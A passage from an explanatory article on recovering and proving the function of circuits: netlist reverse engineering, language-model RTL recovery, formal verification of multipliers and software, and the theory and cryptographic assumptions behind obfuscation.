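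Carries only move towards higher columns, which helps to find the right order for the input wires. In c6288, the lowest bit of either number can affect all 32 output bits, while the highest bit can affect only the top 17. The wires can therefore be sorted by how many outputs depend on each one. The same idea works for adders, and Klix and colleagues used it to identify arithmetic in test designs for two makes of chip. Using the kind of solver that can also prove whole circuits correct, they confirmed the function of 94% of the carry chains, which are rows of connected carry gates.

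A register has no carries, so its bits have no obvious order. Klix and colleagues passed the order along the wires from adders and memories to the registers connected to them, and resolved conflicts between sources by vote. On average, their program found an order for 86% of the groups of bits in the test designs, and 97% of the orders it found were correct.

### The algorithm in an iPhone

The iPhone 7 chip that Klix and colleagues analyzed, which Apple calls Maggie, is a field-programmable gate array (FPGA). An FPGA loads a file at startup that sets its logic and wiring. The team didn't need a microscope because this file was unencrypted and included in the phone's publicly available firmware. They converted it into a netlist of 5,046 gates, including 1,342 one-bit registers and four ready-made units that multiply two numbers and add the result to a running total. Only 36 wires lacked a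 source or a destination, and the team later repaired them by hand.

The team used their own programs and a lot of manual work to assign 83% of the gates to larger structures. The programs found 35 arithmetic units, 118 registers and 160 multiplexers, which are switches that pass on one of several inputs. But the team could not work out the control logic, so they did not know which operations the chip performed or when.

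To get around this, they built a small circuit board that fitted between Maggie and the phone's main board and recorded the signals going in and out. They then fed the recorded inputs to a simulation of the netlist, where they could see the value of every wire at every clock step. In the simulation, almost all the data passed through the four multiply-and-add units. Over many weeks, the team traced the operands of each operation back through multiplexers and registers to their sources, and wrote down the result as an equation. They combined the equations in a Python script, which they checked against the recorded outputs.

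This approach reduced the problem to the states that the chip reached while the team was recording. The script's description of the chip is therefore tested but not proven, and it could miss an operation that the chip performs only in unusual circumstances.

The team could run the script but did not understand the algorithm, so they gave it to an expert in signal processing. The expert found standard filters, conversions between sampling rates and safeguards against overflow, along with the exact constants Apple had chosen. Together these form a controller for the phone's vibration motor. It compares the motor's movement with a stored reference and corrects the difference, so that the solid home button feels as if it clicks.

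The team did not rely on the netlist alone for this interpretation, since they already knew from leaked circuit diagrams, firmware and Apple's patents that the chip controlled the vibration motor. To check their methods against a known answer, they took an open-source signal-processing design called a Hilbert transformer, recovered its algorithm from the gates and gave the code to an expert who did not know what it was. The expert identified it correctly and drew a block diagram that largely matched the official one. Someone who knows the field's textbook designs can evidently identify a circuit's function from its algorithm, at least when the design is a standard one.

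The iPhone study took months, largely because the team had to write new tools. With those tools, they recovered the Hilbert transformer in a few days, and extracting Maggie's equations a second time took days instead of weeks. Separating the control logic automatically remained unsolved.

### A puzzle with only a layout

In 2026 the trading firm Jane Street published the layout of a chip as a puzzle. The file contained the shape of every wire and transistor, and came with sample inputs and outputs. Entrants had until 4 September to recover a netlist, work out the circuit's purpose and find an input that switched on an output called "success". The firm had arranged parts of the circuit to hint at what they did.

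The layout was easier to read than photographs of a real chip. It had no dust or missing layers. Solvers also found that the file still contained the names of the standard cells, so they mainly had to trace the wires between cells and did not have to work out each gate from its transistors.

The circuit turned out to check answers to Star Battle, a logic puzzle. The player places stars in a grid, here 11 × 11, so that every row, every column and every marked region contains two stars and no two stars touch. Some solvers worked this out by studying the circuit section by section. Others turned the netlist into logical equations and gave them to Z3, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of conditions. Z3 could then find an input that switched on the "success" output.

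At least one entrant found the right answer this way and learned only afterwards that the circuit represented a grid of stars. A solver program can thus answer a precise question about a circuit that nobody has described, but it helps less when the analyst doesn't know what to ask. One entrant who had studied the separate sections also found a hidden message that other entrants had missed. Finding it required a different condition on the input.

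### How much still depends on people

Research has concentrated on partitioning and module identification. Karadağ and colleagues found only a few attempts to combine the results into an algorithm, and no method for interpreting the algorithm except manual analysis by experts. Many programs also depend on manually tuned thresholds, and programs from different groups are often based on conflicting assumptions.

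The published tests tend to be easier than analysing a real chip. Almost all the methods require an error-free netlist, which imaging rarely provides. Some need the correct module boundaries in advance, which are hard to find. Others have been tested only on netlists where the optimiser had not merged logic across modules, or on purely arithmetic circuits.

It is also difficult to check how well the methods work. Karadağ and colleagues tried to use all 30 sets of code or data that they found for the 187 papers in their review, which cover chip imaging and FPGAs as well as netlists. They spent at least six hours on each set before giving up, and reproduced the key results of seven papers. Those seven are 4% of all the papers, most of which had released nothing to try, and 39% of the 18 that had both available material and testable results. All 20 tools that the reviewers could obtain ran,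 although 14 needed adjustments. Most failures to reproduce results came from missing netlists, images or scoring programs, which are hard to publish because companies own the chip designs.

### Language models that write the missing code

Language models can attempt more of the work in one go, because they can write RTL code directly from gates. Their answers may be wrong, but a separate program can check each one against the netlist. In *Verified Netlist-to-RTL Recovery with LLM Agents*, Efe, Uludag and Karpuzcu (2026) removed every name from a set of netlists and asked models to recover the code. They required a proof that the code and the netlist always give the same outputs. Since a gate-by-gate copy would pass that test, they also measured

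R = 1 − (logical operators in the answer) / (logical operators in the netlist)

and required R to exceed 60%. A copy scores zero. Code that says "counter + 1" scores well because it replaces a whole chain of XOR and AND gates.

Models that received the entire netlist at once succeeded in 6 of 21 combinations of model and design. With LOCA, which splits the netlist among several copies of the model, they succeeded in 17. LOCA groups one-bit registers by shared control wires and similar connections, as older programs do, and gives each copy all the gates that determine the next contents of one group. Efe and colleagues tried five ways of splitting netlists, and only this one led to recovery.

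The number of gates was a poor guide to difficulty. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 recovered a 486-gate memory queue in all ten runs but failed in all ten on b10, a 111-gate controller. OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol recovered b10 in all three of its runs. Claude Sonnet 5.5 failed three times on a 3,375-gate cipher circuit. Most of these designs are public, so a model might have seen the original code in training. But LOCA also outperformed whole-netlist prompting on five held-out designs, two of them unpublished.

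Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RTLREX*, use a language model in a different way, to direct programs that fit arithmetic formulas. For two input numbers a and b and an output of w bits, a simple formula to try is

y = (c<sub>0</sub> + c<sub>1</sub>a + c<sub>2</sub>b + c<sub>3</sub>ab) mod 2<sup>w</sup>.

Setting both inputs to 0 gives c<sub>0</sub>. Setting only a to 1 then gives c<sub>1</sub>, setting only b to 1 gives c<sub>2</sub>, and setting both to 1 gives c<sub>3</sub>. Four tests are enough if the circuit has this form, and a separate check over all inputs determines whether it does. For a multiplier, c<sub>3</sub> is 1 and the rest are 0.

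If no formula fits, the model chooses further tests. In one circuit, it tested inputs whose sum passed 511. A sum of 511 contributed 511 to the output, but a sum of 512 contributed −512, as happens with a signed 10-bit number, whose largest value is 511. The model corrected the code, which then passed the proof. Tang and colleagues recovered equivalent code for all 30 circuits from a 2022 contest, but these circuits have no registers, so they lack the changing internal states that took up so much time in the iPhone study.

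In LOCA's recovered code, the models also chose readable names for some registers, such as "phase" and "chain". The proofs do not cover these names, because renaming a register does not change the circuit's function.

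## Proving that a circuit multiplies

A grid of 240 adders, like the one Hansen, Yalcin and Hayes found in c6288, is very likely to be a multiplier. But a grid with one miswired adder looks almost the same and gives some wrong products. Formal verification rules out such errors with a mathematical proof that a system meets its specification on every allowed input. A common form is equivalence checking, which proves that two circuits give the same output for every input.

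Software can do this quickly for many circuits. Liew notes that standard solvers usually handle addition, comparisons and bit-by-bit logic, but perform very poorly on problems that need a lot of reasoning about multiplication.

### Decision diagrams and the middle bit

A binary decision diagram is a flow chart for one output bit. It goes through the input bits in a fixed order, branching on 0 or 1 at each bit, until it reaches the answer. Wherever two branches continue in the same way, they merge. For a given order, each function has only one fully merged diagram, so two circuits are equivalent if their diagrams match.

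Merging keeps some diagrams very small. For the XOR of 64 bits, the diagram only has to record whether the number of ones so far is odd or even, so it needs at most two nodes per bit, while the truth table has 2<sup>64</sup> rows.

This rarely works for the bits of a product. The middle column of an n-bit multiplier contains n partial products, more than any other column, and it receives carries from every column to its right. Halfway through the input bits, a great many combinations of the bits already read can still lead to different answers, so the diagram must represent them separately. Randal Bryant proved in 1991 that the diagram for the middle bit of the product grows exponentially with n, whatever the order of the inputs. According to Beame and Liew (2018), in *Towards Verifying Nonlinear Integer Arithmetic*, later work extended this result to more flexible diagrams, including ones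 that can use a different input order on each path.

### How a SAT solver compares two circuits

A SAT solver looks for values of true-or-false variables that satisfy a list of conditions. To compare two circuits, engineers connect them to the same inputs, XOR each pair of matching outputs and OR the results. This combined circuit, called a miter, outputs 1 exactly when the two circuits disagree. The solver then searches for an input that makes the miter output 1, which would be a counterexample. If it proves that no such input exists, the circuits are equivalent.

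Each condition is a clause, a list of options at least one of which must hold. The gate z = x AND y becomes three clauses, "x or not z", "y or not z" and "z or not x or not y". The solver picks a value for a variable, derives what follows, and repeats. When it reaches a contradiction, it identifies the choices responsible, adds a clause that forbids that combination, and returns to an earlier choice.

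All these new clauses follow from a single rule, called resolution, which lets the solver conclude "A or B" from "A or x" and "B or not x". If the solver derives a clause with no options left, no counterexample exists, and the steps leading to that clause are a resolution proof.

In the eight-gate multiplier, for example, an optimiser may delete gate g8 because g4 is 1 whenever g6 is 1. That implication follows in four steps from the clauses of four AND gates.

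| Clause | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| a<sub>1</sub> or not g6 | "g2 or not g6" and "a<sub>1</sub> or not g2" |
| b<sub>1</sub> or not g6 | "g3 or not g6" and "b<sub>1</sub> or not g3" |
| g4 or not b<sub>1</sub> or not g6 | "g4 or not a<sub>1</sub> or not b<sub>1</sub>" and the clause for a<sub>1</sub> |
| g4 or not g6 | the previous line and the clause for b<sub>1</sub> |

Wide multipliers require far more steps, and better solvers have not helped much. Liew notes that the modern solver Kissat did no better than the twenty-year-old MiniSat on multiplier benchmarks from the 2025 SAT Competition.

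A miter also needs a second circuit that is known to be correct, and that circuit must also be verified. Beame and Liew suggest checking laws of arithmetic instead. Suppose a circuit satisfies x × 1 = x and x(y + z) = xy + xz for all inputs, and the adders used in the check are correct. The circuit must then multiply correctly, because every positive y is a sum of ones. These checks were also hard for solvers. In 2016 the solver developer Armin Biere reported that no known technique could check the distributive law beyond 12 bits, or xy = yx beyond 16 bits, when the problem was given as clauses.

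### Turning gates into polynomials

An algebraic proof doesn't require a second circuit for comparison, because the formula ab can serve as the specification. The proof represents each gate as a polynomial that equals the gate's output whenever the inputs are 0 or 1.

| Gate | Polynomial |
|---|---|
| NOT x | 1 − x |
| x AND y | xy |
| x OR y | x + y − xy |
| x XOR y | x + y − 2xy |

Squares never matter, since x<sup>2</sup> = x if x is 0 or 1.

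Li, Li and Xu (2026), in *Arisca*, write the specification as the value of the output word minus the intended function of the input words. For the eight-gate multiplier, this is

S = 8g8 + 4g7 + 2g5 + g1 − (2a<sub>1</sub> + a<sub>0</sub>)(2b<sub>1</sub> + b<sub>0</sub>).

The circuit is correct if S is 0 for every input. To check this, a program works backwards from the outputs, replacing each wire with the polynomial of the gate that drives it, until the only variables left are input bits. It replaces a wire only after it has replaced the output wires of all the gates that wire feeds. Because a bit equals its own square, the program also simplifies x² to x. The resulting polynomial is 0 for every input only if all its terms cancel, so the program checks whether any terms remain.

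Half adders make this easy. A half adder with inputs x and y has the carry c = xy and the sum s = x + y − 2xy, so

2c + s = 2xy + x + y − 2xy = x + y.

The products cancel, so the sum bit plus twice the carry bit equals the sum of the two inputs. Applying this to both half adders gives a complete proof.

| Replacement | Output part of S |
|---|---|
| none yet | 8g8 + 4g7 + 2g5 + g1 |
| 2g8 + g7 = g4 + g6 | 4g4 + 4g6 + 2g5 + g1 |
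| 2g6 + g5 = g2 + g3 | 4g4 + 2g2 + 2g3 + g1 |
| the four partial products | 4a<sub>1</sub>b<sub>1</sub> + 2a<sub>1</sub>b<sub>0</sub> + 2a<sub>0</sub>b<sub>1</sub> + a<sub>0</sub>b<sub>0</sub> |

The last line is (2a<sub>1</sub> + a<sub>0</sub>)(2b<sub>1</sub> + b<sub>0</sub>) multiplied out, so S = 0. This covers all sixteen input pairs without trying any. For a plain 64-bit multiplier, the program takes the same kind of step several thousand times. Beame and Liew mention an early algebraic program that verified 64-bit multipliers in under ten minutes and 128-bit ones in under two hours.

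### A wrong gate leaves a remainder

Suppose that g5, which gives the output bit worth 2, is an OR gate instead of an XOR gate. Its polynomial is now g2 + g3 − g2g3. With g6 = g2g3, the terms from the first half adder become

4g6 + 2g5 = 4g2g3 + 2g2 + 2g3 − 2g2g3 = 2g2 + 2g3 + 2g2g3.

The correct circuit gives only 2g2 + 2g3. The extra term 2g2g3 cancels with nothing, and replacing g2 and g3 with their inputs leaves the remainder

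S = 2a<sub>0</sub>a<sub>1</sub>b<sub>0</sub>b<sub>1</sub>.

The remainder is 2 if all four input bits are 1, and 0 otherwise. The faulty circuit therefore multiplies fifteen of the sixteen input pairs correctly but gives 11 for 3 × 3. An engineer can read the failing input and the size of the error from the remainder. But the remainder depends only on the circuit's function, so it does not identify the faulty gate.

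### Why the polynomials explode

These calculations stayed short because the sum and carry of each half adder could be replaced together. In a full adder, the sum alone is

s = x + y + z − 2xy − 2xz − 2yz + 4xyz,

and the carry, xy + xz + yz − 2xyz, adds four more terms. Together they again reduce to 2c + s = x + y + z. If a program replaces the sum but can't find the matching carry, the extra terms stay in the polynomial and later replacements multiply them. The XOR of ten wires already has 1,023 terms.

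Optimised circuits often hide the matching carry. In the seven-gate version of the 2-bit multiplier, g6 supplies the top output bit and g7 computes g4 AND NOT g6, which is g4 − g4g6. The top two output bits then contribute

8g6 + 4g7 = (4g4 + 4g6) + (4g6 − 4g4g6).

The first bracket is what the eight-gate circuit gives. The second is always 0, because g4 is 1 whenever g6 is 1. An algebra program can't determine this from the gates' names, so it has to rewrite both terms using the input bits, where each becomes 4a<sub>0</sub>a<sub>1</sub>b<sub>0</sub>b<sub>1</sub> and they cancel. Two surplus terms are not a problem, but in a 64-bit multiplier the number of such terms can grow until the program runs out of memory, even though the final answer is 0.

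The sum and carry of a half adder are another source of surplus terms. They are never both 1, so any term that contains both is 0. If a program has identified the half adders, it can delete such a term immediately. Otherwise it replaces the sum and carry separately and multiplies out a long expression that cancels to 0. Li and colleagues call these terms "vanishing monomials" and consider them a key cause of the explosion.

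For this reason, many verification programs have to recover some of the design before they can prove what it does. They begin by searching the netlist for adders, using truth tables as in the last section. Which adders they recover also matters. The method of Subramanyan and colleagues treats the five gates with wires w1 to w5 as one full adder rather than two half adders. Arisca, the program by Li and colleagues, keeps the half adders if an internal wire such as w1 also feeds a gate elsewhere. Treating the five gates as a full adder would then require a second copy of the gate that drives w1, which could eliminate the half adder. On one set of multipliers, Arisca found an average of 1,125 half adders, compared with 1,022 for a widely used library, but slightly fewer full adders.

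The order of the replacements also affects the polynomial's length. Arisca estimates how much each replacement could lengthen the polynomial, tries the most promising one, and undoes it if the polynomial grows too much. It can also use the opposite of a wire. An OR of ten wires has 1,023 terms when written using the wires themselves, but only two when written as 1 minus the product of their opposites.

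### What current programs can verify

Li and colleagues tested Arisca on 310 designs for 64-bit multipliers, allowing up to 10,000 seconds and 32 GB of memory for each. They then repeated the test on versions optimised with two standard scripts, resyn3 and dc2.

| Program | Original designs verified | After resyn3 | After dc2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arisca | 310 | 277 | 222 |
| DynPhaseOrderOpt | 299 | 272 | 222 |
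| RevSCA-2.0 | 245 | 216 | 170 |
| AMulet 2.2 | 243 | 23 | 7 |

Arisca was the only program to verify all the original designs. It failed on 33 circuits optimised with resyn3 and 88 optimised with dc2, although each has the same function as a circuit it had verified. AMulet, which relies on finding an intact final adder, failed on nearly all the optimised circuits.

No single setting of Arisca worked best on every circuit, so it runs several at once and stops when one succeeds. Li and colleagues count only the time of the winning run. By that measure, Arisca was faster than DynPhaseOrderOpt on most circuits, but Li and colleagues do not give an overall speedup. Unlike the other three programs, Arisca also accepts any formula made of additions and multiplications. It verified a signed multiplier for numbers of 127 and 129 bits in 35 seconds, and a circuit that multiplies sixteen pairs of 8-bit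 numbers and adds the products in a third of a second.

In *ReVEAL*, Chen, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) use SAT-based programs, rather than algebra, to check the optimised netlist against a matching unoptimised design. They take this design from a library of 64 for each width, all already proved correct with AMulet. To find the match, they use a neural network to predict, from parts of the optimised netlist, how the original design added up its partial products and which type of final adder it used. They determine how it formed the partial products by ordinary analysis of the netlist.

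SAT solvers can succeed here because the two circuits still share much of their structure. Test inputs reveal pairs of internal wires that seem to carry the same values. Starting near the inputs, the program proves that each pair is equal and merges the two wires, which makes the next pair easier to prove. If the library design has a very different structure, there are fewer such pairs.

A wrong guess by the neural network can waste time but can't lead to a false proof, since every design in the library is a correct multiplier. Chen and colleagues checked one 64-bit multiplier against several library designs. The check against the right design took 3 seconds. Checks against designs with a different final adder took between 3 seconds and 85 minutes, and checks against designs that added up the partial products differently ran out of time. The network always correctly identified how the partial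 products were added up. Its first guess for the final adder was right in 85% of cases, and one of its top three guesses was right in 98%, so ReVEAL tries three designs at once.

With limits of one hour and 8 GB, ReVEAL verified all 64 test circuits at 64 bits after either script, and all 64 at 128 bits after dc2. After resyn3, it verified 63 of the 128-bit circuits and ran out of time on the other. DynPhaseOrderOpt verified between 39 and 55 in each group. ReVEAL took 174 seconds on average, 5.4 times faster than DynPhaseOrderOpt, and used about an eighteenth of the memory. On eight more heavily optimised multipliers, ReVEAL was 13.4 times faster overall than RefSCAT, which rebuilds a reference design from the adders it can find. However, Chen and colleagues took RefSCAT's times from its own paper, and RefSCAT was faster on one of the eight.

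ReVEAL's tests were also narrower than Arisca's. Chen and colleagues left out some Booth multipliers, which process several bits at a time as the Pentium does, because their conversion software could not read them. They left out the Aoki benchmark, which supplied 192 of Arisca's 310 designs, because they could no longer get the smaller versions they needed for training. A multiplier unlike anything in the library would presumably be much harder for ReVEAL.

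Chen and colleagues also rewired three gates in each 64-bit circuit, and an equivalence checker detected the change in 0.05 seconds on average. They used only faults that random testing had already exposed, so a fault that affects very few inputs could take longer to find.

### How long a proof has to be

SAT solvers might struggle with multiplication because no short resolution proofs exist, or because the solvers fail to find them. Biere conjectured in 2016 that even xy = yx has no short proof.

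Beame and Liew disproved this. They constructed proofs for all laws in which no term multiplies more than two variables, including xy = yx and x(y + z) = xy + xz. For plain grids of adders and Booth multipliers, the length of these proofs grows only as a power of the number of bits, n. For Wallace trees, which add the partial products in parallel to save time, it grows as n<sup>O(log n)</sup>, faster than any power but slower than an exponential.

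Even these proofs are too long to be practical. For a plain grid, Liew bounds their length by a constant multiple of n<sup>6</sup> log n, which for 64 bits is about 400 billion steps before any constant factor. In experiments, solvers did not find the proofs even with substantial guidance.

In October 2026, Liew proved that the law (xy)z = x(yz) is different. For all sufficiently large n, every resolution proof of it has at least

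2<sup>Ω((n / log n)<sup>1/4</sup>)</sup>

steps, where Ω stands for "at least some constant times". OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol supplied the main ideas and the core of the proof, which Liew then checked and rewrote.

The proof embeds a pairing problem in the multipliers. The problem is to pair m + 1 people with m chairs, using only pairs from a given list, so that every person and every chair is in exactly one pair. This is impossible because there is one more person than there are chairs. But resolution cannot count efficiently, and for suitable lists it needs exponentially many steps to prove this.

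Liew puts a 1 in x for each person, a 1 in z for each chair and a free bit in y for each allowed pair, and sets all other input bits to 0. The bits are so far apart that carries from different columns never interfere. The multiplier for xy then counts, in a separate column for each chair, how many chosen pairs include that chair. The multiplier for yz does the same for the people. If every count were 1, one particular column would add up to m in (xy)z but to m + 1 in x(yz), so the two products would differ. To rule this out, a solver must prove that the puzzle has no solution.

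The bound covers plain grids and Wallace trees, the circuits that solvers normally use when they translate multiplication into clauses. It still holds if the multipliers keep only the lowest n bits. It doesn't cover Booth multipliers, or methods such as Karatsuba's that don't add up the ordinary partial products. The bound shows that no improvement in how solvers search can avoid exponential growth as n increases, but it doesn't establish that the problem is hard for 64-bit numbers. If the unknown constant were 1, the formula would give fewer than four steps at that size.

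It is also a bound on proving (xy)z = x(yz), which isn't needed to prove that a single circuit multiplies. The law x(y + z) = xy + xz is enough for that, and Beame and Liew's shorter proofs cover this law.

Algebra on whole numbers avoids the bound. The proof first shows that each of the four multipliers outputs the product of its two input words. If the three numbers are X, Y and Z, then (XY)Z = X(YZ) follows by ordinary algebra. Liew states that such a proof takes on the order of n<sup>2</sup> steps, similar to the number of partial products. Nobody yet knows whether algebra can also quickly prove that the two products agree in each bit, because turning an equation between numbers into equations between bits can require exponentially many terms.

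All the major solvers for this kind of problem already avoid the difficulty of proving (xy)z = x(yz) by rewriting products into a standard form before translating the problem into clauses. Algebraic programs can't simply replace SAT solvers. Beame and Liew point out that somebody must first separate the multiplier from the rest of the circuit. On the remaining logic, algebraic programs can handle only problems several orders of magnitude smaller than SAT solvers can.

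### What a proof leaves out

The proof for the eight-gate multiplier assumes that its input bits represent unsigned numbers. In the usual code for signed numbers, the top bit counts as negative, so 10 means −2 and 01 means 1. Their product should be −2, but the circuit outputs 0010, which is 2. The same netlist is correct for unsigned numbers but wrong for signed ones, so the engineer has to specify which applies. In Arisca, the user makes this choice and also assigns the input wires to numbers. A mistake in the specification can lead to a valid proof about a circuit that doesn't do what its users need. The Pentium's built-in check of its division table failed for the same reason.

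A proof about a netlist also doesn't cover physical faults, such as the electrical weakness in some Intel 386 processors.

The verification program can itself have bugs. Li et al. and Chen et al. both found that RevSCA-2.0 rejected some correct multipliers because its search for adders sometimes changed the circuit. One safeguard is to have the program record every step of its proof so that a separate, simpler program can check it. ReVEAL can do this for both the algebra and the equivalence check.

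Even then, a person has to check the definitions. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 translated Liew's theorems into Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, and had to write new definitions of multipliers and resolution. Lean can confirm that the theorems follow from these definitions, but not that the definitions describe what people mean by a multiplier. Liew inspected them and still warns that they could contain errors.

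### Proofs for 123 software libraries

Programs pose the same problem as circuits, and until recently experts needed years to prove things about them. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The proofs total 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source*, 2026).

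The specifications came from fuzz tests, small programs that feed a library many varied inputs and check for crashes. According to a Russian news report, OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), the project automatically turned these tests into formal statements. Claude then proved that no input up to 64 MB causes a failure. There are more than 2 to the power 500 million such inputs, so the tests could only sample them. While working on the proofs, Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that the tests had missed, including a memory error in libexpat, a library that reads XML files.

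EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs cover 239 entry points into the libraries and show that the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. This property is much weaker than the one proved for multipliers, since a multiplication library that always returned 0 could satisfy it. OpenNET reports that in one case Claude did prove that code met a full specification, showing that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, which compresses data, follows the published standard for its format.

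The proofs are about compiled machine code rather than source code. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, explains that this means nobody has to trust the compiler, which may have bugs, and that a single model of the processor works for every programming language. The model must still describe both the processor and Linux correctly. Claude's proofs use a model of RISC-V, a relatively simple processor design. A week later, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presented a proof that covers a complete Linux program on x86, which is harder to model but much more widely used.

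Bugs in code outside a proof can still affect the result. In a public dispute over libcrux, a formally verified cryptographic library, Symbolic Software (2026) describes how a bug in a lower layer of the library caused wrong outputs. Symbolic Software accepts that blaming the lower layer is technically accurate, but argues that this makes no difference to the people whose data was affected.

Keles therefore wants people to stop calling software "formally verified" and to say which property has been proved. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, the difficult part becomes choosing the specification and the model. A multiplier is unusually easy to specify, because its output only has to equal ab. Keles thinks that a database can also have a precise specification, but that a user interface has no formula to prove.

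## Circuits and networks whose function is hard to find

No automatic method could extend the proofs for those 123 libraries to every possible program. This follows from Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 doctoral dissertation. The theorem covers any property of behaviour that some programs have and others lack, such as always multiplying two numbers correctly, and shows that no single method can decide for every program whether it has that property. A question about a program's text, such as whether it contains the word "if", is easy to answer.

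No checker can tell, for every program, whether it multiplies. If one could, it could also tell whether any program P eventually stops. It would only need to check a new program that runs P, discards the result and then multiplies its own inputs, because this new program multiplies if P stops and never gives an answer if P doesn't. Alan Turing proved that no method can determine whether a program stops for all programs.

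Both results assume unlimited memory. A machine with finite memory has finitely many states, so it must either stop or return to an earlier state and repeat forever. In principle, an observer could wait to find out which. A circuit of gates without registers is simpler, because its netlist determines its truth table. The obstacle is the amount of computation needed to work out that table or to find a short description to replace it.

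### Why comparing circuits is hard in general

A reader who guesses that a netlist multiplies can compare it with a multiplier known to be correct. If the guess is wrong, one pair of numbers is enough to show it, and anyone can check that pair quickly by simulation. Deciding whether two circuits differ is therefore in NP, the class of problems in which every "yes" answer has short evidence that can be checked quickly. Deciding whether they are equivalent is the same problem with "yes" and "no" swapped, which puts it in the class coNP. Nobody knows of evidence that is short and easy to check for every equivalent pair.

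Equivalence is also coNP-complete, so a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in coNP. Any list of conditions that a SAT solver might receive can be turned into a circuit that outputs 1 when all of them hold. This circuit is equivalent to one that always outputs 0 exactly when no values satisfy the conditions. A method that quickly compared any two circuits would therefore solve every SAT problem quickly. It would also prove that NP equals P, the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. Most computer scientists think that the two classes differ.

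Finding the smallest circuit that computes the same function as a given one is at least as hard as deciding whether a list of conditions has a solution. A circuit that checks whether its input meets every condition always outputs 0 if there is no solution, so it shrinks to the constant 0. A program that could shrink every circuit to its smallest form would therefore also identify the lists that have no solution.

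These results concern the worst cases among all possible circuits as their size grows, so they don't show that any particular circuit is hard. ReVEAL could verify optimised multipliers because they still had a lot in common with textbook designs, and engineers build most circuits from such designs. coNP-completeness also doesn't establish that hard cases exist, since nobody has proved that P and NP differ. Liew's bound for (xy)z = x(yz) doesn't depend on P and NP being different, but it covers only resolution proofs.

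### Hiding a design on purpose

Some designers want their programs to be unreadable. Companies have long scrambled the code of games and other products to stop users from modifying them. The Ethereum co-founder Vitalik (2026) notes in *Obfuscation* that people regularly undo the scrambling. Attackers broke all 97 programs entered in a 2021 obfuscation contest before it ended.

An ideal obfuscator would produce code that reveals no more than a user could learn by feeding it inputs and reading the outputs. In 2001 Boaz Barak and colleagues proved that no obfuscator can do this for every program. Their proof relies on the fact that someone who has the code, and not just its outputs, can give it to a program as input.

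Suppose a program C returns a secret b when it receives a long password a, and returns 0 for every other input. A second program, D, takes a program as its input and returns 1 if that program turns a into b. Someone who could only run C and D would practically never guess a, so they couldn't tell C from a program that always returns 0. But if they had C's code, however scrambled, they could give it to D and get 1. These programs are contrived, and the theorem leaves open whether many ordinary programs could be hidden perfectly.

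Indistinguishability obfuscation gives a weaker guarantee. It turns a circuit into a scrambled one with the same function. If two circuits have the same size and function, nobody with realistic computing power can tell which one was scrambled. The eight-gate multiplier and its seven-gate version, padded with a spare gate, are such a pair. For circuits this small, an obfuscator could print the truth table, because equivalent circuits have the same one. For larger circuits, it needs a method that runs in time polynomial in the circuit's size.

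Such a method would remove the clues that programs use to divide a netlist into modules. A reader could still run a scrambled multiplier, and the four tests of Tang and colleagues would still suggest the formula ab. But the wiring would no longer show whether the designer had used a plain grid of adders or a Wallace tree.

No circuit in use has this protection, because the known methods are far too slow. Vitalik puts the running time of the most rigorous ones above λ<sup>10</sup>, where λ measures the desired security and is usually 100 or 120. For λ = 100, that is more than 10<sup>20</sup> steps. In *Obfuscation (Part II)*, Vitalik (2026) describes a newer design called diamond iO, which is much faster but relies on less tested assumptions and is still infeasible.

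### Whether the assumptions still hold

Jain, Lin and Sahai proved that indistinguishability obfuscation exists if three problems are hard enough.

| Assumption | What must be hard |
|---|---|
| Learning parity with noise (LPN) | Recovering secret numbers from many linear equations, a small fraction of which contain random errors |
| Local pseudorandom generators | Telling a stretched random string from a truly random one, although each bit depends on only a few bits of the original |
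| Decision linear (DLIN) | Telling whether one hidden exponent is the sum of two others, in groups that allow an operation called a pairing |

Of the three assumptions, DLIN is now the one in doubt. Cryptographers build its groups from elliptic curves, and Jain, Lin and colleagues (2022) had already pointed out that a quantum computer would break it. Ordinary computers became a concern too in December 2026, when Anthropic (2026), in a joint statement with OpenAI, announced that unreleased models at both companies had helped researchers find weaknesses in some of the mathematics that protects the internet. The companies did not say which mathematics. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, infers from the wording of a US government advisory that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than cryptographers thought.

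No public paper explains the weakness, and int08h (2026), in *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked*, says the weakness might or might not affect pairings. A worse sign for DLIN came a few days later. Abrams (2026), in *Ethereum Foundation says widely used cryptography is weak*, reported that today's computers could attack a system used by privacy apps such as Tornado Cash, which relies on pairings, but could not attack ordinary Ethereum wallets.

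A fast attack on curves of one size would not by itself refute DLIN, which is about how the difficulty grows with the size of the group. But the proof requires that difficulty to grow much faster than any polynomial, so an attack could violate this requirement without being fast enough to threaten every group in use. The theorem remains valid, but it is currently unclear whether its conditions hold.

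The autumn's announcements do not mention LPN or local generators. *Towards Worst-case Hardness for Low-Noise LPN* (Aggarwal, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) still treated LPN as a foundation of cryptography in September, but that was before the December news. Replacing the generators wouldn't help with DLIN. *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Bilinear Maps and LPN Variants* (Ragavan, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan, 2024) replaced them with a second form of LPN, but its method still needs pairings.

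Another approach uses lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions. Its basic problem, learning with errors (LWE), resembles LPN but adds a small error to every equation. In November Anthropic reported a quantum algorithm for structured versions of LWE. Aaronson (2026) concludes in *Now It Can Be Told* that these versions no longer count as hard for quantum computers. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group of cryptographers, Anthropic found no better attack on unstructured lattices, and none for ordinary computers.

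However, unstructured LWE alone is not enough for obfuscation. In *Obfuscating Pseudorandom Functions is Post-Quantum Complete*, Branco, Jain and Srinivasan (2025) note that all current lattice methods need additional, newer assumptions, many of which researchers have broken. It is not known whether any obfuscation can withstand quantum computers.

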